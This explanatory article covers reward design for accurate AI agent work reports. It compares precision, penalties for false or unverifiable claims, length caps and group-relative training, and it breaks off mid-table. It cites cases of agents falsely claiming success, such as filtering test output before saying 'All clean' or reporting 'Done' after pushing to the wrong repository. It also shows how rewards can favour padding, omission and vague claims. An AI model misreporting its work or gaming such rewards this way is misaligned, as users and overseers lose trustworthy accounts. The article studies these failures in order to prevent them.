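# Turning claim-by-claim verdicts into one reward for accurate agent reports

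## What does a reward for report accuracy have to measure?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands, looking things up or changing someone's booking. At the end, it usually writes a work report, an account of what it did and what resulted. A coding agent's report might be a paragraph or two on which bugs it fixed, which tests it ran and what it left undone.

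People rely on these reports because they rarely watch the agent work. A developer who hands over a task reads the report first, and sometimes reads nothing else. A second agent that picks up the job later also starts from the report. But the reports are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled for *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's final report is "not a reliable proxy for its execution".

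One remedy is to train agents to report accurately, which requires a numerical reward. A checker, typically another language model with access to the records of the task, can split a report into statements and give each one a verdict. A formula called the scoring rule then combines these verdicts into a single reward. A poorly designed rule can teach an agent to say very little, pad its report with trivia, or leave out what went wrong.

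### Claims and verdicts

A claim is one checkable statement taken from a report. "I fixed the login bug and all the tests pass" contains two claims. The records are whatever the task left behind that a checker can consult, such as the commands and their output, the changed files, or the state of a database. The checker gives each claim one of three verdicts: supported if the records show it is true, contradicted if they show it is false, and unverifiable if they show neither. S, C and U are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unverifiable claims, and T = S + C + U is the total.

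In practice, it can be hard to separate contradicted claims from unverifiable ones. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". According to the remaining line, Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line shows that a check ran but not whether it found any problems, so the claim is unverifiable from those records. A later check found a formatting error, and once that result is included, the same claim about the same code is contradicted.

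A verdict is therefore always relative to a set of records, which is also why some researchers classify claims differently. Yang and colleagues label both contradicted claims and claims that go beyond the evidence "Unfaithful", but they don't apply the label merely because an agent skipped a test. Grouping the two kinds of claim is reasonable for detecting bad reports. For a reward, it is better to separate them at the start, since a designer may want to penalize a falsehood more than an unsupported assurance.

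### Good work and accurate reports

Most agents already train on some reward for the task itself, such as whether the tests pass or the database ends up in the right state. That reward may not make their reports accurate, and Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect it may even make them less accurate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, they studied over 20,000 real coding sessions and found that as overall friction between developers and agents fell, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of what remained. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that current rewards favour correct code and completion-oriented responses, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

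A task reward scores a failed run the same whether the agent reports the failure honestly or falsely. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program inspects the final state and awards 1 or 0. Advani used word patterns to sort the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message. In 616, the agent told the customer that it had completed something it had not, such as a refund or a cancellation. In 753, it admitted that it could not finish, asked how to proceed or handed over to a human. The other 361 fit neither description cleanly. Human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. All 1,730 runs earned zero, so training on that reward alone gives an agent no incentive to replace a false message with an honest one.

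Agents also sometimes complete a task but give a false account of it, which a check of the final database can't detect. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that had earned full marks on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of them contained at least one violation. That range includes agents that broke company policy or ignored a customer's stated wishes, so it is not a rate of false reports. But three of the six checks used concern what the agent told the customer: whether it described the rules correctly, whether it had taken the actions it said it had taken, and whether its prices, dates and confirmation numbers matched what its tools had returned.

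Both benchmarks concern conversations with customers, but coding reports show the same split between the quality of the work and the accuracy of the report. In one session from Yang and colleagues, an agent correctly created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when there were actually 10.

A second session is a stronger case against inferring the truth of a report from test results. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. A reward based on the tests would have counted the run as a success, because the tests didn't check whether the agent had delivered the work.

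The report needs its own score, separate from the score for the work it describes. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce, after its main answer, a second output stating where the answer had fallen short of its instructions. A separate reward model scored the second output for honesty only, so admitting to cheating did not lower the reward for the answer. Scoring compliance and confession separately gives four possible outcomes and lets training reinforce an honest admission of failure. A confession covers less than a work report, since it concerns compliance with instructions and not everything that happened, but a work report can be scored separately in the same way.

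### Why only differences count

The training method in question is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an update to the model makes highly graded attempts more likely in future. A popular form of it is group-relative training, which began with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the yardstick for each of them. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question; the better-known *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16. Each attempt gets an advantage:

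advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as depending entirely on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same prompt.

Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the advantages, because the mean also rises by ten. Doubling every reward doesn't change them either, because the standard deviation also doubles. In a group of two, the better attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the worse gets −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.9 or 0.01. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps do matter. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the training signal fades.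 So if a scoring rule gives a good report and a useless report the same score, and they are the only two in a group, training doesn't favour the good one.

### Where claim-by-claim scoring came from

Grading text one claim at a time comes from research on factual writing, where the text is a biography or an encyclopaedic answer and the evidence is Wikipedia or a web search. None of the metrics from that research was built for agents reporting on their own work.

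In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and had annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58%, though that figure is now only of historical interest.

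Min and colleagues noted that their metric gives every fact equal weight. It also measures precision but not recall, so a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer too often. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests. Its average excluded those requests, which Min and colleagues thought probably raised its score.

Wei and colleagues followed in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which used Google Search instead of Wikipedia and covered topics beyond biographies. They also introduced a score, F1@K, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall based on how long people like an answer to be. Adding recall changed which model ranked first. Among the models that HalluLens lists, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8, but scored 73.5 on F1@64, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0.

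Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) thought in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted far too much. Their annotators found that it produced "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping statements, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Each of these counts toward the score. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements about a specific event or state that outside evidence could settle. In 360 comparisons of the two methods' claim lists, annotators preferred SAFE's 26 times.

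VeriScore also began with three verdicts, close to the three used here: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and only 9 contradicted (2.8%), so Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported". That was sensible for web search, which seldom returns a page that refutes an obscure claim. It looks like a poor precedent for work reports, because a single line in an agent's own test log can refute "all tests pass".

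*VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims. VeriScore also still has an old weakness. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all credit a supported claim even if it is irrelevant to the question. When they filtered out the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

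### Four reports on the same work

A constructed example makes it easier to see what different scoring rules do. An agent had to fix three bugs, A, B and C. It fixed A and B. It did not fix C, it left 4 tests failing, and it deleted a configuration file by mistake. A list of reportable facts, meaning the facts an accurate report on this task should state, therefore has five entries:

1. Bug A is fixed.
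2. Bug B is fixed.
3. Bug C is not fixed.
4. Four tests fail.
5. The configuration file is gone.

The last three are failures. Coverage is the share of the list that a report contains.

Now suppose the agent could have written any of four reports about this work.

FAITHFUL makes 8 claims, all of them supported. They include all five reportable facts, along with some ordinary detail.

OVERSTATED also makes 8 claims. Six are supported, including the fixes to A and B. The records contradict one claim, "fixed C". The other is that the changes "will hold up in production", which no record of the task could confirm or refute. OVERSTATED does not mention the failing tests or the deleted file.

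TERSE consists of one claim, "I edited three files". It is true.

PADDED makes 20 claims. Two are "fixed A" and "fixed B", seventeen are trivially true (the agent opened this file, that folder exists), and the last is "fixed C".

The simplest scoring rule is plain precision, S / T, which is FActScore's formula applied to a work report.

| Report | S | C | U | T | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
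| FAITHFUL | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| OVERSTATED | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 of 5 | 0.75 |
| TERSE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| PADDED | 19 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 2 of 5 | 0.95 |

FAITHFUL and TERSE tie for first place, even though a user learns from FAITHFUL that a file needs restoring and a bug needs another look, and learns almost nothing from TERSE. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, and TERSE is an extreme example of that.

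PADDED scores much higher than OVERSTATED, even though both contain the same falsehood about C and the same two useful facts. The main reason is PADDED's seventeen trivial truths, which shrink the false claim's share of the total. OVERSTATED also has an extra unverifiable claim, but without it OVERSTATED would still score only 6/7, or 0.86.

Group-relative training makes this worse than it looks in the table. If the four reports form one group, the mean reward is 0.925 and the standard deviation is about 0.103, so FAITHFUL and TERSE each get an advantage of +0.73, OVERSTATED gets −1.70 and PADDED gets +0.24. Because PADDED's advantage is positive, the update would make the agent more likely to write a report that falsely announces a fix, provided the report also contains enough filler.

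Scoring by coverage alone separates FAITHFUL from TERSE but doesn't penalize false claims, so an agent could list all five facts, invent ten more and still get full marks.

In a real training run, each attempt would involve different work and leave different records. The example holds the work fixed so that only the reports vary. Yang and colleagues suggest doing the same in evaluations by comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one based on the same records, with the same task credit for each.

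FAITHFUL clearly ranks first, but the order below it is less obvious. TERSE gives the user no information but doesn't mislead them, while OVERSTATED gives them two real facts and a falsehood they may act on. Most people would probably prefer TERSE, though someone who only wants to hear about bug A might not. Any scoring rule implies some ranking of the two, even if its designer didn't notice.

### What the designer has to choose

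A large family of scoring rules has the form

reward = (a·S + b·C + c·U) / D

where a, b and c are the values of a supported, a contradicted and an unverifiable claim, and D is whatever the rule divides by. Plain precision sets a to 1, b and c to 0, and D to T. None of those settings is forced.

Precision gives zero to both "fixed C", which is false, and "will hold up in production", which is merely a boast. A designer could instead make b negative and set c anywhere between b and a. The denominator is a separate decision. Dividing by T let PADDED dilute its false claim, but with no denominator, every extra true statement adds reward, so seventeen trivial truths would each add a little.

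The formula also gives "fixed C" the same weight as a remark that some folder exists, even though a user decides whether to ship the code based on the first claim and does nothing with the second. Giving claims different weights would reflect this, but a person or model would have to decide which claims are critical.

Omissions are harder to penalize, because no choice of a, b, c or D can account for them. OVERSTATED never mentions the deleted configuration file, so the omission produces no claim or verdict and adds nothing to S, C or U. To penalize it, the scorer has to build a list of reportable facts from the records before reading the report. The scorer also needs a rule for whether omitting a failure carries a larger penalty than omitting a success.

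Finally, the rule has to account for the reward for the task as well as the report's score. Suppose that in one attempt the agent fixes all three bugs but misstates how many tests it ran, and in another it fixes two and reports everything correctly. If the rule adds the two rewards, their relative sizes determine which attempt the training reinforces. If it keeps them separate, as OpenAI did with confessions, each reward can apply to its own part of the text, and the agent can be penalized for the missing fix without being penalized for admitting it.

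## What should a supported, a contradicted and an unverifiable claim each be worth?

Only the gaps between rewards matter in training, so the designer can freely set two of the values, here +1 for a supported claim and 0 for silence, which means leaving out a claim the agent could have made. The designer must then choose k, the penalty for a contradicted claim, and u, the value of an unverifiable one.

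### The break-even point

Suppose for now that the checker can settle every claim and that the scoring rule simply adds up the values. An agent is considering a claim that has probability p of being true. The claim earns +1 with probability p and −k otherwise, so its expected value is

p − k(1 − p)

Silence earns 0. The claim is therefore worth making only if this value is above zero, which rearranges to

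p > k / (1 + k)

The agent needs to be more than 50% sure when k is 1, 80% sure when k is 4, and 90% sure when k is 9. When k is 0, any chance of being right is enough.

The table applies the rule to the four reports from the constructed example, with OVERSTATED's one unverifiable claim worth 0 for the moment.

| k | Break-even | FAITHFUL | OVERSTATED | TERSE | PADDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
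| 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8 | −3 | 1 | 10 |

TERSE overtakes OVERSTATED once k passes some value between 4 and 9. PADDED comes first in every row, and no sensible k fixes that, because the problem is the number of claims rather than the penalty for a false one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets the confidence threshold first and derives the penalty from it. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and giving 0 for "I don't know". Setting k to t/(1 − t) makes the break-even point exactly t. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The paper criticises current benchmarks because nine of the ten popular ones it examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. These include SWE-bench, which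 tests whether a software patch passes unit tests. Under such grading, k is 0 and guessing is always better than abstaining. OpenAI's web article of the same name makes the same argument and also recommends penalising confident errors more than uncertainty.

They also want the threshold written into the prompt. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies with the user and the application, so any fixed number is somewhat arbitrary. If the prompt includes the number, the model can at least adapt to it.

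k should probably be higher for work reports than for quizzes. An agent can raise p by rereading the test output before it writes "all tests pass", while a model answering trivia from memory can do little to raise it. Requiring 90% confidence from the agent should therefore deter few honest claims.

A designer could also avoid choosing k by asking the model how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, from the usual reward for correctness. If the model gives a probability of 0.9, it loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and on average it loses least by stating its true confidence. The paper proves that the combined reward favours answers that are accurate and well calibrated. This reward would suit a report that includes claims like "I'm 70% sure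 this fixes the crash", but most work reports don't give probabilities, and an unverifiable claim provides no outcome to compare a stated probability with.

### What models have learned from rules like this

The direct experiments used short factual questions, which a model either answers or declines. These questions differ from work reports, but they isolate the choice between making a claim and making none.

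Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained models on the same rule, rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and "I don't know" 0. In their earlier runs, they compared it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The models trained with the penalty scored higher under the penalty rule in all six pairings of three models with two question sets. But their final average scores were between −0.04 and +0.03, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

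The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B in four variants, with the threshold stated in the prompt. Before training, the model answered 79% of the test questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Afterwards, depending on the variant, it answered 28% to 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those answers wrong. The model had clearly become more cautious, but it had not learned to follow the threshold closely. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points, and by about the same amount in a variant whose training reward ignored the threshold in the prompt. Differences between the variants were too inconsistent across training runs to show which was best.

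Terven and colleagues point to one difficulty that carries over directly to work reports. If every attempt in a group answers the question, a higher t subtracts the same amount from every reward, and the advantages don't change. The same thing happens with k. If every attempt makes N claims and the checker can settle all of them, then

S − kC = (1 + k)S − kN

so k only stretches and shifts the rewards, and group-relative training ignores both. The penalty starts to matter when some attempts make fewer claims than others. An agent that writes "all tests pass" in every single attempt can't learn to leave it out, however large k is.

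Silence can earn a reward other than 0, but a careless choice of that value can greatly shift the confidence threshold for answering. KnowRL, a training method that Amatya and colleagues reran, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being correct, an attempt earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever p is below 2/3. In four of their five runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In the fifth, which combined a supervised warm-up with a lower learning rate, it declined about 0.2%. The reward weights were the same in all five runs, so the break-even point alone can't explain why the model declined almost everything in four of them.

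Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a much gentler scheme, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining, which puts the break-even point at 0.1. Even so, one model's rate of wrong answers on trivia questions fell from 61.5% to 27.9%, while its rate of correct answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9%. Most of the drop in wrong answers came in the first 40 training steps, before accuracy had risen much. Models seem to learn to decline sooner than they learn to answer more accurately, which is a reason to start with a modest k and watch how many claims the reports contain.

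### When the records can't settle a claim

Now let q be the probability that the records can settle the claim one way or the other, and assume for simplicity that this doesn't depend on whether it is true. The expected value becomes

q × [p − k(1 − p)] + (1 − q) × u

If a claim is 90% likely to be true and 60% likely to be checkable, and k = 4, the first part is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.30, so the whole claim is worth 0.30 + 0.4u. It is worth making if u is above −0.75.

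A designer can ignore unverifiable claims (u = 0), penalize them slightly, or treat them as false (u = −k). The table shows how that claim and three simpler ones score under each policy.

| Policy | 90% likely true, 60% checkable | True, but nothing logged it | False, worded so nobody can check | False and checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| u = −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −4 |
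| u = −4 | −1.30 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The two middle columns are identical in every row. For any value of u, a scoring rule based only on verdicts gives the same score to an honest statement about an unlogged event and a falsehood that nobody can check.

### Counting them as false

With u = −k, the expected value simplifies to pq − k(1 − pq), so the agent gains from making a claim only if pq, the chance that the claim is both true and checkable, exceeds k/(1 + k). For the claim above, pq is 0.54 and the threshold is 0.8. Even a claim the agent knows to be true isn't worth making unless the records are more than 80% likely to confirm it. Suppose an outside service timed out once and then worked, and the tool logged only the final success. The user might well want to know about the timeout, but an agent trained under this policy would learn not to mention it.

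How often honest claims would lose reward depends on the quality of the records, and evidence from biographies suggests that the effect can be large. Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%, although the model's text had not changed. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two methods also moved from below the untrained model to above it. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a change in how much of its command output the system keeps.

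Their human audit gives another reason not to treat every unsupported claim as false. Two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts from VeriScore, which counts unsettled claims as unsupported. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. They agreed on just 78% of the claims, so some were hard for people to judge too.

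If accepted and rejected claims were equally common, those two rates would mean the checker rejected about 27% of the claims that the evidence supported. At k = 4, a claim the agent knew to be true and well evidenced would be worth 0.73 − 4 × 0.27, or about −0.3. In general, such a claim is worth stating only if the checker accepts claims like it more than k/(1 + k) of the time. An unreliable checker therefore limits how large k can be.

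The error rate is lower for coding reports. FaithDetector, a checker that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged only about 2% of the accurate claims in real work reports. At that rate, a claim that is certain to be true still earns about 0.8 on average, even with k = 9. However, the test excluded claims that the human annotators couldn't resolve, so it doesn't measure how the checker would handle unverifiable ones.

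### Leaving them out

Setting u to 0 avoids penalizing the honest statement about the timeout, but it also leaves vague claims unpenalized. OVERSTATED loses 4 points for "Fixed C" when k is 4. If the agent had written that its changes "substantially address the issues behind C", a checker might well have called the claim unverifiable, and the agent would have lost no points.

Some of the claims that go unpenalized this way are bad, though Yang and colleagues note that a lack of support doesn't make a claim false. They collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected. They couldn't classify 56 of them because the records didn't establish the relevant state of the work, so about one in seven would have gone unpenalized under this policy. All 395 claims were already in dispute, so the proportion is weak evidence about unverifiable claims in general.

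Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried an even more lenient policy. They trained a model to answer real users' questions and, in one variant, rewarded it for the share of its claims that web documents didn't contradict:

reward = (S + U) / T

A "conflict-only" reward penalizes only contradicted claims, so an unverifiable claim earns as much as a supported one. This makes sense when a search returns only irrelevant pages. A reward for supported claims would then punish good answers for the search engine's failure, whereas the conflict-only reward gives every answer the same score, so the failed search doesn't skew training. But the model trained this way learned to make statements that were true but less relevant to the question, and it did worse on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of answers.

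The experiment shows that a model can still drift into safe but irrelevant answers when its claims don't need support. It doesn't show that leniency toward unverifiable claims caused the drift, because the same team saw similar behaviour when they rewarded only supported claims. Their main reward, which scores a whole answer 1 or 0, also doesn't penalize unverifiable claims, and it left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged.

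### Charging a small fee

A penalty of 0.25 for unverifiable claims (u = −0.25) orders the cases better. The claim that is probably true and probably checkable still scores 0.20, so the agent keeps making it, while the uncheckable falsehood now scores less than saying nothing. Any u between −0.75 and 0 would have both effects, though the lower limit depends on the claim. A claim that is 90% likely to be true but only 20% likely to be checkable is worth 0.10 + 0.8u, so the agent would leave it out once u falls below −0.125.

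The penalty still applies to the honest report of the timeout. It also punishes a vague claim less than a plain lie. If one attempt in a group of two makes a checkable false claim (−4) and the other makes a vague one (−0.25), the vague attempt gets an advantage of +1. Training will make the vague claim more likely until some attempt leaves it out.

Agents can also affect what ends up in the records. In the Biome case, the output the agent filtered out might have contradicted "All clean." Nothing suggests that it was trying to hide anything. But if the penalty is 0.25 for an unverifiable claim and 4 for a contradicted one, training would reinforce this kind of filtering even when it is unintentional. The penalty for an unverifiable claim could instead be larger when the agent could easily have kept or produced the evidence, and zero when its tools had no way of recording the event. This would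 be harder to check, because the checker would have to judge what was possible as well as what happened, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### Would a fee make the agent run the missing check?

The penalty for an unverifiable claim is meant to encourage the agent to check the claim first. An agent that runs the check can report either result truthfully and earn +1. Compared with making the claim unchecked, that is a gain of 0.70 − 0.4u, less some allowance for the time and computing the check takes. Before that allowance, the gain is 0.70 with no penalty and 0.80 with a penalty of 0.25 (u = −0.25), so most of the incentive comes from the +1 for a supported claim.

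An agent can also earn the same point with less work. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that initialisation with the mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The records support both statements, so the agent would earn 2 points without running anything more. That report is much better than the original, and this part of the reward is meant to encourage accurate reporting. But if the designer wants the agent to test the plugin properly, the reward for the task will have to provide the incentive.

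If the report's score trains only the text of the report, as with OpenAI's confessions, it can't reinforce a test that the agent ran beforehand. To do that, the score also has to train the agent's earlier actions, and at least one attempt in the group has to run the test.

No published experiment has measured whether a penalty changes how often agents check their work, and Yang and colleagues say that the effect of training on claim-by-claim feedback is still untested. Such training could encourage unnecessary checks. In one case, an agent reported that the command "npm install" had generated package-lock.json, which it normally does. The file had been absent before, and the command had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained against that detector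 might learn to list the folder after every routine command, which would make its claims easier to verify but slow its work without improving accuracy.

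## Does the score favour short reports or long ones?

A rule that adds up claim values ranks PADDED first at every value of k. Other rules divide by the number of claims, or stop giving credit after a certain number. Whether a rule favours short or long reports depends on how one more claim changes the expected score. The experiments below used factual writing, so they apply to work reports only by analogy.

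### Adding up claim values

When a rule adds up the claims' values, the total is the number of claims times their average value. If the average is above zero, a report twice as long with the same mix of claims scores twice as much. If the average is below zero, a shorter report with the same mix scores higher, and an empty one scores highest.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to prefer higher-scoring answers. An answer gains points for facts that agree across several sampled answers and loses points for facts that don't. Without the penalty, the trained model made about as many claims as a model trained to prefer the longest answer. A model trained to prefer the shortest answer made very few claims and still had poor precision.

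Adding claims can also lower a report's total score even when its average claim scores above zero. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. If claims are spread evenly over the words, those in the additional 400 words were about 89.5% accurate. With k = 9, where the break-even point is 90%, the average claim in the longer biography still earns 0.05, but the additional claims lose about 0.05 each on average. The shorter biography therefore gets the higher total.

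Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model was running out of facts it had learned reliably. Precision fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, and planting an error in the first sentence barely changed the accuracy of the rest. An agent writing a work report, by contrast, has a log containing hundreds of facts it can state with near certainty, such as every file it opened and every command it ran. It can therefore keep adding claims that earn +1 long after it has reported everything useful.

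### Dividing by the number of claims

Under plain precision, adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the score from S/T to an expected (S + p)/(T + 1). The new score is higher only if

p > S / T

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the report's current precision. FAITHFUL has a precision of 1, so any claim that is less than certain lowers its expected score. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that no other code used the deleted configuration file. The user would probably want to know this, but including it lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.994, so training discourages it. OVERSTATED, with a precision of 0.75, gains from any claim that is more than 75% likely to be supported. The rule is stricter for more accurate reports, which seems backwards.

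Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used smoothed precision instead:

smoothed precision = S / (T + 1)

The extra 1 avoids a division by zero when a report contains no claims. It also has the same effect as adding one unsupported claim to every report, which lowers the score of a long report less than that of a short one. A perfectly accurate report scores 1/2 with one claim, 8/9 with eight and 20/21 with twenty.

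This breaks the tie between FAITHFUL and TERSE. A new claim now raises the expected score if its probability of being true is above S/(T + 1). For FAITHFUL that threshold is 0.889, so the agent can gain by including the claim about the configuration file, which it is 95% sure of. But PADDED now scores 19/21, or 0.905, which is more than FAITHFUL's 0.889. A report with one false claim outscores FAITHFUL once it has 18 claims in total.

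The score gain from each extra true claim shrinks quickly as a report gets longer. A ninth true claim would add 0.011 to FAITHFUL's score, while a forty-first would add only 0.0006 to the score of a perfect forty-claim report. Standard group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies even tiny gaps, so if every attempt is perfectly accurate, the longest one still gets the largest advantage. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO that skips this division and so doesn't magnify those gaps.

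### Bonuses, caps and length penalties

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that precision doesn't measure completeness, so metrics such as FActScore and SAFE often add a length penalty that lowers the score of texts with too few facts. They object that a text with more facts doesn't always cover its subject better, even when none of the facts are repeated.

Another early solution is to cap recall. F1@K calculates it as min(S/K, 1), so supported claims beyond the first K don't increase it. A third option is a logarithmic bonus, λ·log(1 + S), where λ sets its weight. Each additional supported claim adds less than the one before, but the bonus has no upper limit.

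The table applies these rules to the four reports. The sum uses k = 4 and scores unverifiable claims as 0. The bonus uses λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, and K is 8.

| Report | Sum | Precision | Smoothed precision | Smoothed precision plus bonus | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | 8 | 1.00 | 0.889 | 1.109 | 1.00 |
| OVERSTATED | 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.861 | 0.75 |
| TERSE | 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.569 | 0.22 |
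| PADDED | 15 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 1.204 | 0.97 |

Only the capped score puts FAITHFUL alone in first place, and PADDED is close behind. The bonus widens PADDED's lead over FAITHFUL from 0.016 to 0.096. It also lowers the threshold for adding a ninth claim to FAITHFUL from 0.889 to about 0.80, so the agent becomes more likely to include doubtful details.

The capped result depends heavily on K. If K were 20, FAITHFUL would score 0.57 and PADDED 0.95, because padding still raises the score until the report reaches the cap. For factual writing, researchers often set K to the median number of claims across the models they are comparing, as *Only Say What You Know* does with supported claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call this constant "semi-arbitrary" and prefer to report the number of supported claims directly. Amatya and colleagues found that different pools of models gave values of K from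 5 to 29 for biographies. The untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.442 to 0.331 over that range, although its text did not change. A median makes even less sense for work reports, since a one-line fix and a week-long migration need different numbers of claims.

Some designers penalize length directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts nothing up to a certain length, then an amount that grows steadily until it reaches 1 at a maximum length. If the penalty starts at 300 words and the maximum is 400, an answer of 350 words loses 0.5. This stops endless padding, but it penalizes a word about a deleted file as much as a word about a folder that exists.

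A correction based on average length has the same problem. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models scored higher when prompted for longer answers. One model's median length rose from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one. The benchmark therefore adjusts scores to a reference length. This adjustment is reasonable for comparing models, although asking for detail changes what a model writes as well as how much. In a reward for work reports, it would lower the score of a long report even when a lot had gone wrong and the user needed to know all of it.

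Longer answers are not always more informative. The method in *Only Say What You Know* trains models on answers after an editor model has removed unreliable material. It shortened Qwen3-14B's answers by about 61%, while the model's average F1@K rose from 67.5 to 73.1.

The logarithmic bonus counts only supported claims. A bonus that counts claims without checking whether they are true is riskier. Wang and colleagues tried one because their models had started giving shorter answers under an all-or-nothing reward. They compared the number of claims in each answer with the number in the original model's answer, and gave more reward for a higher ratio, up to 1. The model wrote more, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-form benchmarks.

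### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The most informative experiment on length comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a reward with three parts:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·R

R is 1 if the untrained model, acting as judge, prefers the answer to its own, and 0 otherwise. The judge writes its own answer before comparing the two. The weight on R is μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 in total.

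After a supervised warm-up on 3,000 questions, the model trained on about 4,000 more, attempting each one four times. Scoring during training was practical only because the team had cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They then tested the model on six sets of questions. The original VeriScore checked the claims, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is the share of those comparisons that the trained model won.

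| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Smoothed precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
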